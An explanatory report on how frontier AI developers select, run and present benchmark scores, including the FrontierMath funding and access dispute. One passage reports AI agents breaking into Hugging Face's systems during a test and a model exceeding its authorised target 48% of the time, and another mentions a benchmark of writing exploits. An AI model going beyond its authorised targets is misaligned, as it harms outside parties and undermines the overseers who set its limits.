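# How frontier AI developers target prominent benchmarks in model releases

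## What is a benchmark score in a model release, and how is it produced?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. In this report, "developers" are the companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. When a developer releases a model, its announcement usually includes a chart or table comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of its predecessor and competitors. A headline benchmark is one that appears in the announcement's opening text, first chart or first table.

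A benchmark score measures how a model performs under a particular set of test conditions, though it is easily mistaken for a property of the model alone. Somebody chose each of those conditions. SWE-bench, ARC-AGI and FrontierMath come up repeatedly in arguments over such choices. They have little in common, so it helps to look at a task from each.

### One task from each benchmark

*SWE-bench* tests whether a model can repair software. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, where programmers share code and report issues with it. They kept 2,294 changes, each of which resolved a reported issue and came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. The model receives the issue report and the whole codebase, which averages 438,000 lines, and has to edit the code to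 resolve the issue.

One task concerns sympy, a library for symbolic algebra. A user reported that the function kernS crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" because the code used a variable before giving it a value. A test that the model never sees while it works calls kernS on the same text and checks that it returns the correct expression. The model must also avoid breaking the rest of the library, so a second group of tests, which passed before the edit, must still pass afterwards.

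ARC-AGI, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a solver can learn a new rule from very little information. In versions 1 and 2, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. For example, the rule might be to fill closed green outlines with yellow. The solver must infer the rule from the pairs and apply it to a new grid.

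Version 3 replaces the pairs with small games. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has at most five keys, an undo and a click. No instructions explain what the keys do or what counts as winning. In the game with the code ls20, the player has three lives, and pressing keys at random has a 1 in 355 chance of winning the first level. The later levels require what the player worked out in the earlier ones.

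The foundation scores each level of these games by dividing the number of actions a capable human needed by the number the model needed, and squaring the result. If the human took 10 actions and the model took 100, the model earns 1% for that level. A 30% score on SWE-bench or FrontierMath means that the model solved 30% of the tasks, but a 30% score on ARC-AGI-3 does not mean that it won 30% of the games.

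FrontierMath consists of original, very hard mathematics problems, which the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. *Calabi-Yau at 50*, by He (2026), who wrote problems for the benchmark's hardest tier, reproduces a public sample problem by the number theorist Ken Ono. The problem defines two functions, one by an infinite sum and one by an infinite product. The solver must find the smallest prime that meets four conditions, use it to take a limit of an expression in the two functions, and compute a whole number from the result. The answer has about seventy digits. The paper says that mathematicians outside the relevant branches of number theory could not even understand the question.

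According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model submits a short Python function that returns the answer. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero. The reasoning doesn't count towards the score, which keeps grading simple. A model has almost no chance of guessing a seventy-digit number, but one that finds it by making a shrewd, unproved assumption earns the same point as one that could have written out the proof.

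### Who can see the problems

The SWE-bench tasks, solutions and tests are all public because they come from GitHub. The tests are "hidden" only in the sense that the model doesn't get them during the attempt. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) warned that models trained on internet text had probably been trained on the tasks already. This is usually called contamination, meaning that a model's training data contains test problems, solutions or close copies of them, whether or not anyone intended it.

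The obvious defence is to keep problems private. Epoch AI has published 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems and keeps the rest private, although OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to a subset. The term "held-out set" is narrower and means problems that the benchmark's owner withholds from a particular developer so that outsiders can check that developer's score.

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. The semi-private games are not fully private because ARC Prize has to send them to a company's servers to test its commercial model. ARC Prize requires these companies not to retain the data, but acknowledges in its testing policy that some may still leak over time. The fully private games are used in a public competition, and very few people have access to them.

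Scores on the public and semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games are different measurements, so one developer's public score can't be compared with another's semi-private score. ARC Prize's documents conflict on which set is harder. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes the private games as significantly more difficult, while the testing policy describes the public ones as harder. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the benchmark and 13.3% on the public games with ARC Prize's software, which fits the paper's description better.

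### From task set to published figure

In August 2024, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-4o had solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. The score is a good example because OpenAI published most of the settings used to produce it, although the model is long obsolete and the announcement was for the release of a benchmark, not a model.

OpenAI chose the tasks with the original SWE-bench team, after finding that many of the 2,294 tasks in the original set were unfair. One required the exact wording of a warning message that wasn't in the fault report. Three programmers, from a group of 93, reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and a serious objection from any one of them removed the task. This eliminated about 68% of the tasks, and OpenAI assembled the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. GPT-4o had scored 16% on the original set, and the new selection, perhaps helped by a more reliable testing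 environment, doubled that score with no change to the model. OpenAI argued that it had removed impossible tasks rather than merely hard ones, and pointed out that scores also rose within individual difficulty bands. Readers can check this because the tasks and the programmers' verdicts are public. For two later models, o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks, citing infrastructure trouble, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

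OpenAI also chose the model version. A footnote identifies it as the snapshot of 13 May 2024, since one product name can cover several snapshots. When several companies host a model, the choice of host can also affect the score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes bugs and instabilities at the hosting company as the biggest source of evaluation errors, especially for new models.

The next choice is the harness, the software around the model during a test, which includes its prompts, tools, memory and handling of long conversations. OpenAI tried several open-source harnesses, and the 33.2% score came from the best of them, Agentless. OpenAI disclosed this in its announcement, and anyone can inspect Agentless. The choice of harness can affect a score more than the choice of model. On an easier subset of SWE-bench, the older GPT-4 scored 2.7% with one harness and 28.3% with another.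 When an outside body runs the test, it usually picks the harness. Developers may object, as OpenAI did when changing two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

Newer models have a setting, which GPT-4o lacked, for reasoning effort, or how much a model reasons before it answers. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost, and a single model can appear as a series of connected points, one for each effort level. A developer that reports only one score has to choose one of these levels. Other limits also affect the score. Epoch AI allows a model 1,000,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per FrontierMath problem and requires an answer once it has used 660,000, while ARC Prize caps the cost of a run at $10,000.

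OpenAI stated in another footnote that it ran GPT-4o once on each task. ARC Prize also reports a single run. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, runs some tests once and others three or five times, according to its published method, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

A grader then marks each answer as correct or incorrect. On SWE-bench the grader is a set of hidden tests, and on some other benchmarks it is a second language model. The grader can also record failures that the model didn't cause. When Anthropic's engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, up to 6% of tasks failed because of errors in the company's computing cluster.

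GPT-4o scored 33.2%, or 166 of 500 tasks. Few published scores are documented this thoroughly. LayerLens' *What a benchmark score actually measures* found that 96.5% of 101,955 reported results lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce the test. LayerLens has a commercial interest in that finding, so the exact percentage deserves some caution.

### Repeated attempts and small samples

Models answer with some randomness, so a second attempt may succeed where the first failed. The notation pass@k stands for the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and pass@1 is the ordinary single-attempt score. If a model solves a task with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and it fails k independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. Hence

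pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a task 20% of the time, the probability that it fails ten times in a row is 0.8^10, or about 0.11. It therefore solves the task at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time.

This holds for a single task, but it doesn't convert a whole benchmark's pass@1 into its pass@10. Suppose a model solves half the tasks 40% of the time and never solves the other half. Its pass@1 is again 20%, but its pass@10 is just under 50%, because more attempts don't help with the tasks it never solves. A task also counts as solved under pass@10 if any of the ten attempts is correct, but a user without the answer key still has to work out which attempt that is.

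Readers can badly misread a score if they overlook how the test was run, because the same model can have several scores on the same benchmark. A LessWrong post from early 2025, *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, gave OpenAI's o3-mini 20% on FrontierMath with eight tries and 32% with a Python tool. A comment on the post compared OpenAI's 32% with the 11% that Epoch AI had reported for the same model and benchmark.

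The selection of problems also adds random variation to a score. If we treat a benchmark's n problems as a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, the standard error of a score p is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a 25% score on 50 problems, that is about 6 percentage points, so a 95% range, roughly two standard errors in each direction, runs from 13% to 37%. FrontierMath's hardest tier has only 43 problems, so each is worth 2.3 points. GPT-4o's score on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2 points.

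A five-point lead on a 50-problem test is weak evidence that one model is better, although the comparison is somewhat more precise when both models answer the same problems. Averaging repeated runs reduces the noise from the model's randomness, but not the uncertainty from having so few problems.

### Four ways to raise a score

People often run together four practices that can all produce the same higher number.

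| Practice | What changes | Where the gain should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a skill that the test measures | The model gets better at, say, tracing faults in unfamiliar code | On other tests of that skill, and in use |
| Training on look-alike tasks | The model practises on new tasks of the same form | On fresh tasks of that form, less surely elsewhere |
| Training on the test itself | The model learns the test's own problems or answers, by design or by accident | On those problems |
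| Choosing favourable test conditions | Nothing in the model | Wherever users run the model under the same conditions |

Whether training on look-alike tasks is fair depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Jimenez and colleagues, whose benchmark measures a skill that people learn by practice, published a training set of 19,000 issues and fixes from 37 other projects and kept those projects out of the test. The ARC Prize Foundation wants to measure how a model handles tasks it has not prepared for, and practice would distort the result. In *ARC-AGI-3*, it therefore classes training on synthetic look-alike games as overfitting, along with harnesses that contain strategies for the games, and aims to discount both on its official leaderboard.

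Test conditions also vary in how favourable they are. OpenAI defends its two ARC settings by saying that its own products use them, which is reasonable if the score is meant to show what customers will get. The same argument would not justify reporting the best of ten attempts for a product that answers once.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. A benchmark score is useful as a sign of wider ability, but it becomes less useful the more developers raise it without improving that ability.

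## How do developers choose which benchmarks to feature?

A developer can make a launch look better by choosing which tests to show, even before it settles on a harness or an effort level. The opening paragraph of a launch post has room for about three benchmarks, chosen from a much larger pool. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) covers 267 launch posts, model cards (the technical documents that accompany a release) and similar reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta published for their flagship models between January 2023 and October 2026. It counts 166 benchmarks that at least two of the five companies reported, excluding human exams, leaderboards and internal tests with no public description.

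### How a test reaches the lead

Recognition from researchers doesn't seem to have much influence on which benchmarks developers feature. Barres and colleagues also gathered 321 benchmark papers that had won awards or prominent slots at six major conferences. Only 13 of those benchmarks appear among the 166 or on the benchmark lists of Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI. By contrast, 58 of the 166 are on one of those lists, according to the study's totals. Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI may be following the developers, or the developers may be following them. The study also counts any mention in a document, so it doesn't distinguish a headline result from a line on page 200.

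The rise of ARC-AGI gives a better idea of what developers look for. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report that four frontier developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI) published ARC-AGI scores in model cards during 2025, and they call it an industry standard on that basis. They run the benchmark, so they have an interest in calling it a standard, but anyone can check the model cards. Meta is not among the four, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) found it on only 9 of the 20 main benchmarks studied.

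ARC-AGI is useful for marketing because its puzzles are easy for people and used to be very hard for machines, which makes progress simple to explain. An outside body also verifies the scores, so a company can get an endorsement that it couldn't get from a test it runs alone. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post of 3 September 2026, quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, calling the model the best his foundation has tested. It also quotes Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath.

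Once several rivals report a benchmark, leaving it out becomes awkward. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) took the headline tables from five release reports (one each from Anthropic and OpenAI, three from Chinese developers) and kept the benchmarks that appeared in at least two. It assumes that a benchmark several developers chose independently is "load-bearing evidence of capability". But the choices are probably not independent, because each developer wants competitors' numbers beside its own, and the easiest way to get them is to run the same benchmarks.

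### Five launches compared

| Launch | Benchmarks in the lead |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, December 2024 | SWE-bench Verified, Codeforces, AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-1 |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | LMArena, Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond, MathArena Apex |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | SWE-bench Verified |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | FrontierMath Tier 4, ARC-AGI-3, ExploitBench |
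| OpenAI GPT-6.2, November 2026 | Agents' Last Exam, Terminal-Bench-Science, Vals Science Index |

OpenAI presented o3 in a broadcast months before releasing it. Codeforces is a programming contest site, AIME is an American school mathematics contest, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

Google and Anthropic launched models within a week of each other, and each led with a benchmark on which its model ranked first. Gemini 3 Pro had the top rating on LMArena, where people vote between two anonymous answers. Opus 4.5 had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, 80.9%. OpenAI followed on 11 December with GPT-5.2, which scored 80% on SWE-bench Verified, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. OpenAI's most striking claim was about GDPval, a test of office work that it had built itself. GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval,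 while Fortune (2025) reported scores of 59.6% for Opus 4.5 and 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Astra's post is the easiest to examine because it ends with long tables, with 40 rows in total. Thirteen rows have no competitor scores, although a footnote accounts for some of the gaps. Astra comes first or ties for first in 22 of the other 27. The post also reports five results where Astra trails, but readers have to scroll a long way to find them. One is on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, where Astra scored 57.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

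ExploitBench, one of the three headline tests, is an odd choice for a product launch because it measures an ability that customers can't use. It tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards that ship with the product, and the public version refuses to write such attacks. The result matters for judging how dangerous the model is, but OpenAI lists it among the achievements in the opening paragraph.

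OpenAI also acknowledged that models may have encountered these older flaws before, so it built a second version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%. This is arguably the more informative comparison, but OpenAI led with the perfect score.

Eleven weeks later, OpenAI featured a different set of tests for GPT-6.2. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens with Agents' Last Exam, which tests multistep professional work, followed by two science tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews major releases in his newsletter thezvi, listed nine benchmarks from the post's charts, and none of Astra's three headline tests is among them. Six of the nine had appeared in Astra's tables, in the same or an earlier version, so OpenAI was mostly giving more prominence to tests it already ran.

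The charts also plot scores against cost. Mowshowitz observed that in most of them, Anthropic's best models score about as well as OpenAI's but cost much more at any given score. He described the charts as "somewhat selected" to look that way.

Developers can change how prominently they feature a benchmark from one release to the next, as OpenAI did with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one number. At the September launch, Astra scored 61.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol 60.9, while three Anthropic models scored higher than both, and OpenAI put the index in the tenth row of its tables. In November it gave the index a chart. The new Astra was still behind Anthropic, with 62 points to 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, but the cost per task had fallen from $6.24 to $4.00, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026). The model had also improved, since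 the old Astra scores about 57 on the newer version of the index, and both changes made the index more flattering to OpenAI.

Cost comparisons depend heavily on the settings chosen for the rival model. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra ran at its "xhigh" effort setting and Fable at its maximum, and that Fable's score covers 113 tasks while Astra's covers 122. On the Artificial Analysis index, at least, the extra effort adds little to Fable's score, since thezvi reports that Fable scores 62 on xhigh, level with Astra.

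### Why tests disappear

Saturation explains most of the turnover. A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so near the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between models. o3 had already scored 96.7% on AIME 2024, and AIME is absent from Astra's tables. GPQA Diamond remains, but the six models listed for it all score between 92.6% and 96.0%. Codeforces is also gone. Saturation explains its removal less well because its ratings have no maximum, although Chollet and colleagues record a perfect result by an AI system at the 2025 ICPC, the leading university programming contest.

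FrontierMath and ARC-AGI stayed in the lead of OpenAI's announcements between o3 and Astra only because their owners had produced harder versions. Astra then scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI announced that the model "saturates" both. A saturated test is nearly useless for comparing later models, but reaching saturation makes an excellent headline the first time. Neither test was in the lead in November.

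Whether a benchmark is saturated can depend on the test conditions. In ARC Prize's results, which thezvi reproduces, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with software that uses OpenAI's own features, but 70.3% with ARC Prize's standard software.

SWE-bench went for a different reason: OpenAI withdrew from SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 after finding faulty tests in it.

OpenAI promoted GDPval with GPT-5.2 but left it out of Astra's tables, and the reason is unclear. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that Astra ranked well below GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA v2, Artificial Analysis's own version of the benchmark. In November, OpenAI returned GDPval to its charts as an internal "v2", on which the new Astra scored 6.2 points higher than the old one. OpenAI may have been between versions in September and had no current results to show, or it may have seen a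 result it didn't like. The timing fits both explanations, and OpenAI has not published the scores that would show which is right.

Omitting benchmarks can also make it harder for others to compare models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, or MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the two tests on which Indian models did best. Leading models had scored above 90 on MMLU, so dropping it was reasonable, but the paper warns that a company may also omit a test because of its cost or how it makes the product look.

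Most of the turnover in featured benchmarks would happen even if every developer were scrupulous. Readers would learn almost nothing from a launch post that still led with MMLU, and exam questions can't measure whether a model can operate a computer. Models now do longer and messier jobs, and new tests reflect that. Barres and colleagues found workplace conditions, such as approvals, deadlines or conflicting documents, in 1 of 49 prominent benchmarks published before 2023 and in 42 of 129 from 2026. Two of the study's authors work at Mercor, which supplies AI developers with expert-made training data and has a stake in demand for such tests, but the launches themselves show the same trend.

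The shortage of good tests also limits which benchmarks developers can feature. *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (Lambert, 2026) argues that developers know much more clearly how to raise scores than anyone knows how to create meaningful tests at the frontier. When good tests are scarce and stop being useful within months, replacing them frequently does not prove manipulation.

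When developers change which benchmarks they feature, their releases become harder to compare. The o3 and GPT-6.2 launches, two years apart, led with entirely different benchmarks, so a reader who relied on the headline results could not calculate a like-for-like gain between them. Outside testers provide some of the missing comparisons. ARC Prize, for example, still runs new models on the first version of ARC-AGI.

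### Tests that developers build themselves

OpenAI's tables include several tests that the company created. BrowseComp measures how well a model finds obscure facts on the web, and HealthBench Professional measures how well it answers medical questions. LifeVal, which OpenAI promoted with GPT-6.2, covers difficult everyday tasks.

Developers have good reasons to build their own benchmarks. They see what millions of customers ask for and where their models fail, and they can afford to hire professionals to write realistic tasks. GDPval covers 44 occupations, which few university groups could manage. Sometimes a developer has information that nobody else has. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. An outsider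 would have struggled to design that test as quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

But the developer then designs the test, runs its own models on it and often grades the answers. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 graded the Claude models, and a grader may favour answers written in the style of its own model family. When Claude Fable 5.1 refused a question, OpenAI used Claude Opus 5 as a fallback, so the 58.1% listed for Fable 5.1 partly reflects Opus 5's answers. OpenAI discloses both decisions in a footnote, and they may be sensible, but a competitor would probably have made different ones.

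The results don't suggest crude rigging. On BrowseComp, Astra's score of 91.5% is less than a percentage point above Claude Opus 5's. When OpenAI introduced GDPval in 2025, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did better than GPT-5, a result that a company would be unlikely to arrange if it wanted the test purely for advertising. The more serious problem is that, once a test exists, its developer decides when to run it, which rivals to include and whether to publish the results at all.

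Whether outsiders can check a developer's results depends largely on their access to the benchmark. OpenAI released some of the original GDPval tasks, which allowed Artificial Analysis to build the version on which Astra did badly. GDPval v2 is internal, so nobody else can repeat the measurement. In Astra's tables, OpenAI labels eight of the 40 rows "internal". OpenAI's post describes Astra as the world's most aligned model, meaning the one that best keeps to what its users intend, but only one of the six alignment rows includes a competitor's score, and that row is an internal test.

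Customers also build tests, which makes it harder to separate outside benchmarks from in-house ones. GPT-6.2's charts include FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, and a legal benchmark named after the legal software company Harvey. Staff at both firms had praised Astra in the September launch post. As customers, both firms have reason to want honest tests, but they are also OpenAI's launch partners.

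### What a leading score is worth

A new high score gives reporters something to write about. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* remarked that Astra's launch, like others, came with "a new tranche of benchmarks", and then repeated three of the scores. IBTimes UK put the 5% cost claim in its headline but mentioned the unequal settings only in the article. Scores also help developers answer bad publicity. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 four weeks after GPT-5.1, Fortune presented the launch as an attempt to silence concerns that the company was falling behind Google and Anthropic.

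The evidence on customers and investors is less direct. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of earlier research, found repeated arguments that companies use benchmarks in their marketing to attract both groups. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) makes a similar case and adds that criticism has hardly reduced the use of benchmarks in promotion, partly because nobody has a better alternative. These arguments are mostly scholars' interpretations of company behavior, and neither work includes an internal document showing that an executive chose a test because it would sell. A leading score probably also helps recruitment, since researchers like to join the company that is ahead, but this is a guess.

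OpenAI's own statements are better evidence of why it features these scores. AFP's *OpenAI beefs up GPT models in AI race with Google* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the company called mathematical abilities "closely tied to progress toward general intelligence". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can match people across most intellectual work. Few customers need a model to solve research mathematics or unfamiliar puzzle games, but success at both is good support for a claim about general intelligence, and OpenAI put both in the lead of its Astra announcement. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that he personally believed the company had reached AGI.

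Kamradt, whose praise OpenAI had printed in its launch post, wrote separately that ARC Prize was not claiming Astra was AGI, Live Science reported. He added that the foundation had said from the start that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not be proof of AGI.

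## Who paid for FrontierMath, and who could see its problems?

Epoch AI builds FrontierMath and tests models on it, but OpenAI paid for the original problems, owns them and can see most of the answers. The public learned this in stages over the winter of 2024–25, after OpenAI had used the benchmark to promote a model.

### From the launch to the o3 announcement

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, with problems by more than 60 mathematicians. Its main attractions were that the problems were difficult, new and unpublished. The best models of the time solved less than 2% of them. The paper that described the benchmark did not mention OpenAI.

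On 20 December 2024, OpenAI presented o3 and announced that the model had solved 25.2% of the FrontierMath problems. Epoch announced its partnership with OpenAI and updated its paper the same day. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes the new footnote: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." A reader could take "support" to mean money, technical advice or computer time, and Epoch did not yet explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see them.

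Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the benchmark's first three tiers as running from undergraduate problems to ones that would suit an advanced graduate student. The research-level problems of Tier 4 came later. A model could therefore reach 25% mostly on the easier problems, though the score impressed people partly because FrontierMath had a reputation for research-level mathematics.

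### What Epoch admitted in January

In January 2025, one of Epoch's contractors complained in a post on the forum LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. They had signed non-disclosure agreements covering the problems. According to the post, most of them believed that their work would stay private and that only Epoch would use it. This mattered to anyone willing to help measure AI but not to help a particular company improve it.

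Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised. He said the contract had stopped Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). He also confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had promised not to train on them, he wrote, but only in "a verbal agreement".

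Later that month, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms in more detail.

| Matter | Terms as of January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Ownership | OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned |
| Problem statements | OpenAI receives all of them |
| Solutions | OpenAI receives all except those to a planned set of 50 |
| Testing | Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results |
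| Sharing | Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to give the questions and answers to anyone else |
| Publicity | Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal its involvement |

Epoch had asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November launch but received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. Until then, the contract kept Epoch from naming OpenAI to contributors, but it didn't stop Epoch from telling them that an AI company was paying. Epoch told some of them and not others, so many didn't know that any AI company was involved.

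Besiroglu first wrote as if the held-out set already existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch was still developing it and could not vouch for OpenAI's score until it had tested o3 on those problems. So when OpenAI announced the 25.2%, Epoch had no finished held-out set to check the score independently.

### Three different accusations

Critics alleged that OpenAI and Epoch hid OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, that OpenAI had privileged access to the problems, and that it was allowed to train on them. Some of these accusations have much stronger evidence than others.

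Epoch has admitted that it did not disclose OpenAI's involvement. OpenAI shares the responsibility, since the contract let it decide when the public found out, and it gave permission just in time for its own announcement. For about six weeks, anyone who read about FrontierMath had good reason to think that no AI developer was involved.

Both organisations also confirm the access, and OpenAI needed at least the problems to run its own tests of o3. Anthropic and Google could not get the same problems from Epoch unless OpenAI agreed.

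Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and asked OpenAI to say whether it had trained on the material directly or indirectly. Meyer had asked the company a similar question and had no answer by 21 January. Within days, Nat McAleese of OpenAI publicly denied that the company had trained on the problems. He said OpenAI downloaded FrontierMath long after freezing o3's training data, and looked at o3's results only after choosing the version to announce.

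The dates fit his account reasonably well. OpenAI tested o3 on a version of the set from 26 November 2024, 24 days before the announcement. The wiki systems-analysis.ru lists a smaller version with 119 problems from 22 October. Unless OpenAI received problems in earlier batches, it had at most about two months with any of them.

Still, a denial from the company is weak evidence by itself, and a verbal promise adds little. Outsiders can't inspect the training data, so a written promise would have been nearly as hard to check, although breaking one would have carried a clearer legal risk. Glazer said that he believed the score and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about it. The economist Paul Romer thought this naive. He argues in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that in a market where one firm may take nearly everything, a false claim only has to be believed until the firm has secured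 its lead. That is a sound reason not to rely on OpenAI's reputation, but it isn't evidence about o3 in particular.

### How access can help without training

The promise covered training, and a developer can get a good deal out of a benchmark without training on it.

One way a developer can raise its score is to use the benchmark to choose between checkpoints, the saved versions of a model that accumulate during training. Suppose a developer has ten checkpoints of equal ability, and random variation gives their scores a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 3 points above the true level on average, so a developer that reports it gains about 3 points from luck alone. If the checkpoints do differ, the developer will also tend to pick the one that happens to suit these problems.

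A developer that has the benchmark problems can also use them to choose its prompts and tools. It can try twenty prompts and pick the one that gets the most correct answers for the official run. It can also find out whether the model tends to run out of tokens or needs a particular mathematics library.

The problems can also guide the choice of training topics. If a model keeps failing in algebraic geometry, the developer can buy or generate more practice material in that field. The developer has still kept its promise as worded, because no FrontierMath problem enters the training data. The model would probably get better at algebraic geometry in general, so some of the gain would be real. But the developer would be focusing on topics that raise its score on this test, and its rivals wouldn't know which topics those were.

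OpenAI could also measure its score in private as often as it liked and feature the benchmark only when the result was good, while its competitors depended on Epoch for a score.

If McAleese's account is right, OpenAI did not use FrontierMath to choose a checkpoint or training topics for o3. His denial covered o1 and o3, so it doesn't settle how OpenAI used the problems for later models.

### Epoch's test of the released o3

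OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, four months after the demonstration. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch published its own results on 18 April. The model solved about 10% of the problems.

There are several ordinary explanations for the gap between Epoch's result and OpenAI's December figure, though critics saw it as confirmation that the figure had been inflated. OpenAI had hinted at one explanation in the original broadcast. BusinessGhana quotes Mark Chen, the company's research chief, saying that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that OpenAI let the model use much more computing while it answered. The o3 result on ARC-AGI from the same broadcast also relied on heavy computing. OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score that was in line with what Epoch found, but OpenAI had led with the higher number.

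The model had also changed. Candid.Technology quotes Wenda Zhou, of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying that the company had optimised the released o3, unlike the demonstration version, for cost and general usefulness.

Epoch AI notes in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that OpenAI used 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. It also says that OpenAI may have had a more powerful harness, and that Epoch took no part in OpenAI's runs.

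The new problem set is unlikely to explain the gap on its own. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If those 180 problems carried over into the larger set, a model that solved the same 45 and failed all 110 newer problems would still have scored about 15%. Epoch's 10% has a margin of error of roughly 3.5 points either way. So the model, the computing power, the harness or some mixture of them must also have made a difference.

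Epoch's test neither confirms nor refutes the December score, because Epoch tested a different model under different conditions. It did show that the model customers got solved less than a quarter of FrontierMath under Epoch's standard conditions. The question of access also remained, since OpenAI could see most of the 290 problems as well.

### Later terms and later disclosures

Romer's prediction that OpenAI would never let Epoch test o3 independently was wrong, at least for the released model. His objection to the held-out set has held up better. Under the January terms, OpenAI would receive the held-out problem statements but not the solutions. Romer pointed out that if Epoch could find mathematicians to solve the problems, OpenAI could pay others to do the same.

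These terms still applied to the first three tiers when Epoch tested GPT-5.4 in 2026. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had access to all 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3 and to the solutions for 237 of them. For the other 53, OpenAI had the problems but not the solutions.

OpenAI also funded Tier 4, but on better terms. OpenAI could see 28 of the original 48 unpublished problems, along with their solutions. Epoch withheld both the statements and the solutions of the other 20, so OpenAI couldn't hire someone to solve them.

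Even so, Epoch has to send the problems to a model to test it. It tested GPT-5.2 Pro by entering them on the ChatGPT website, so the problem statements passed through OpenAI's computers. Epoch keeps the solutions, but after the first test, the secrecy of the statements depends partly on how the developer handles its users' data. ARC Prize has the same difficulty with its semi-private games.

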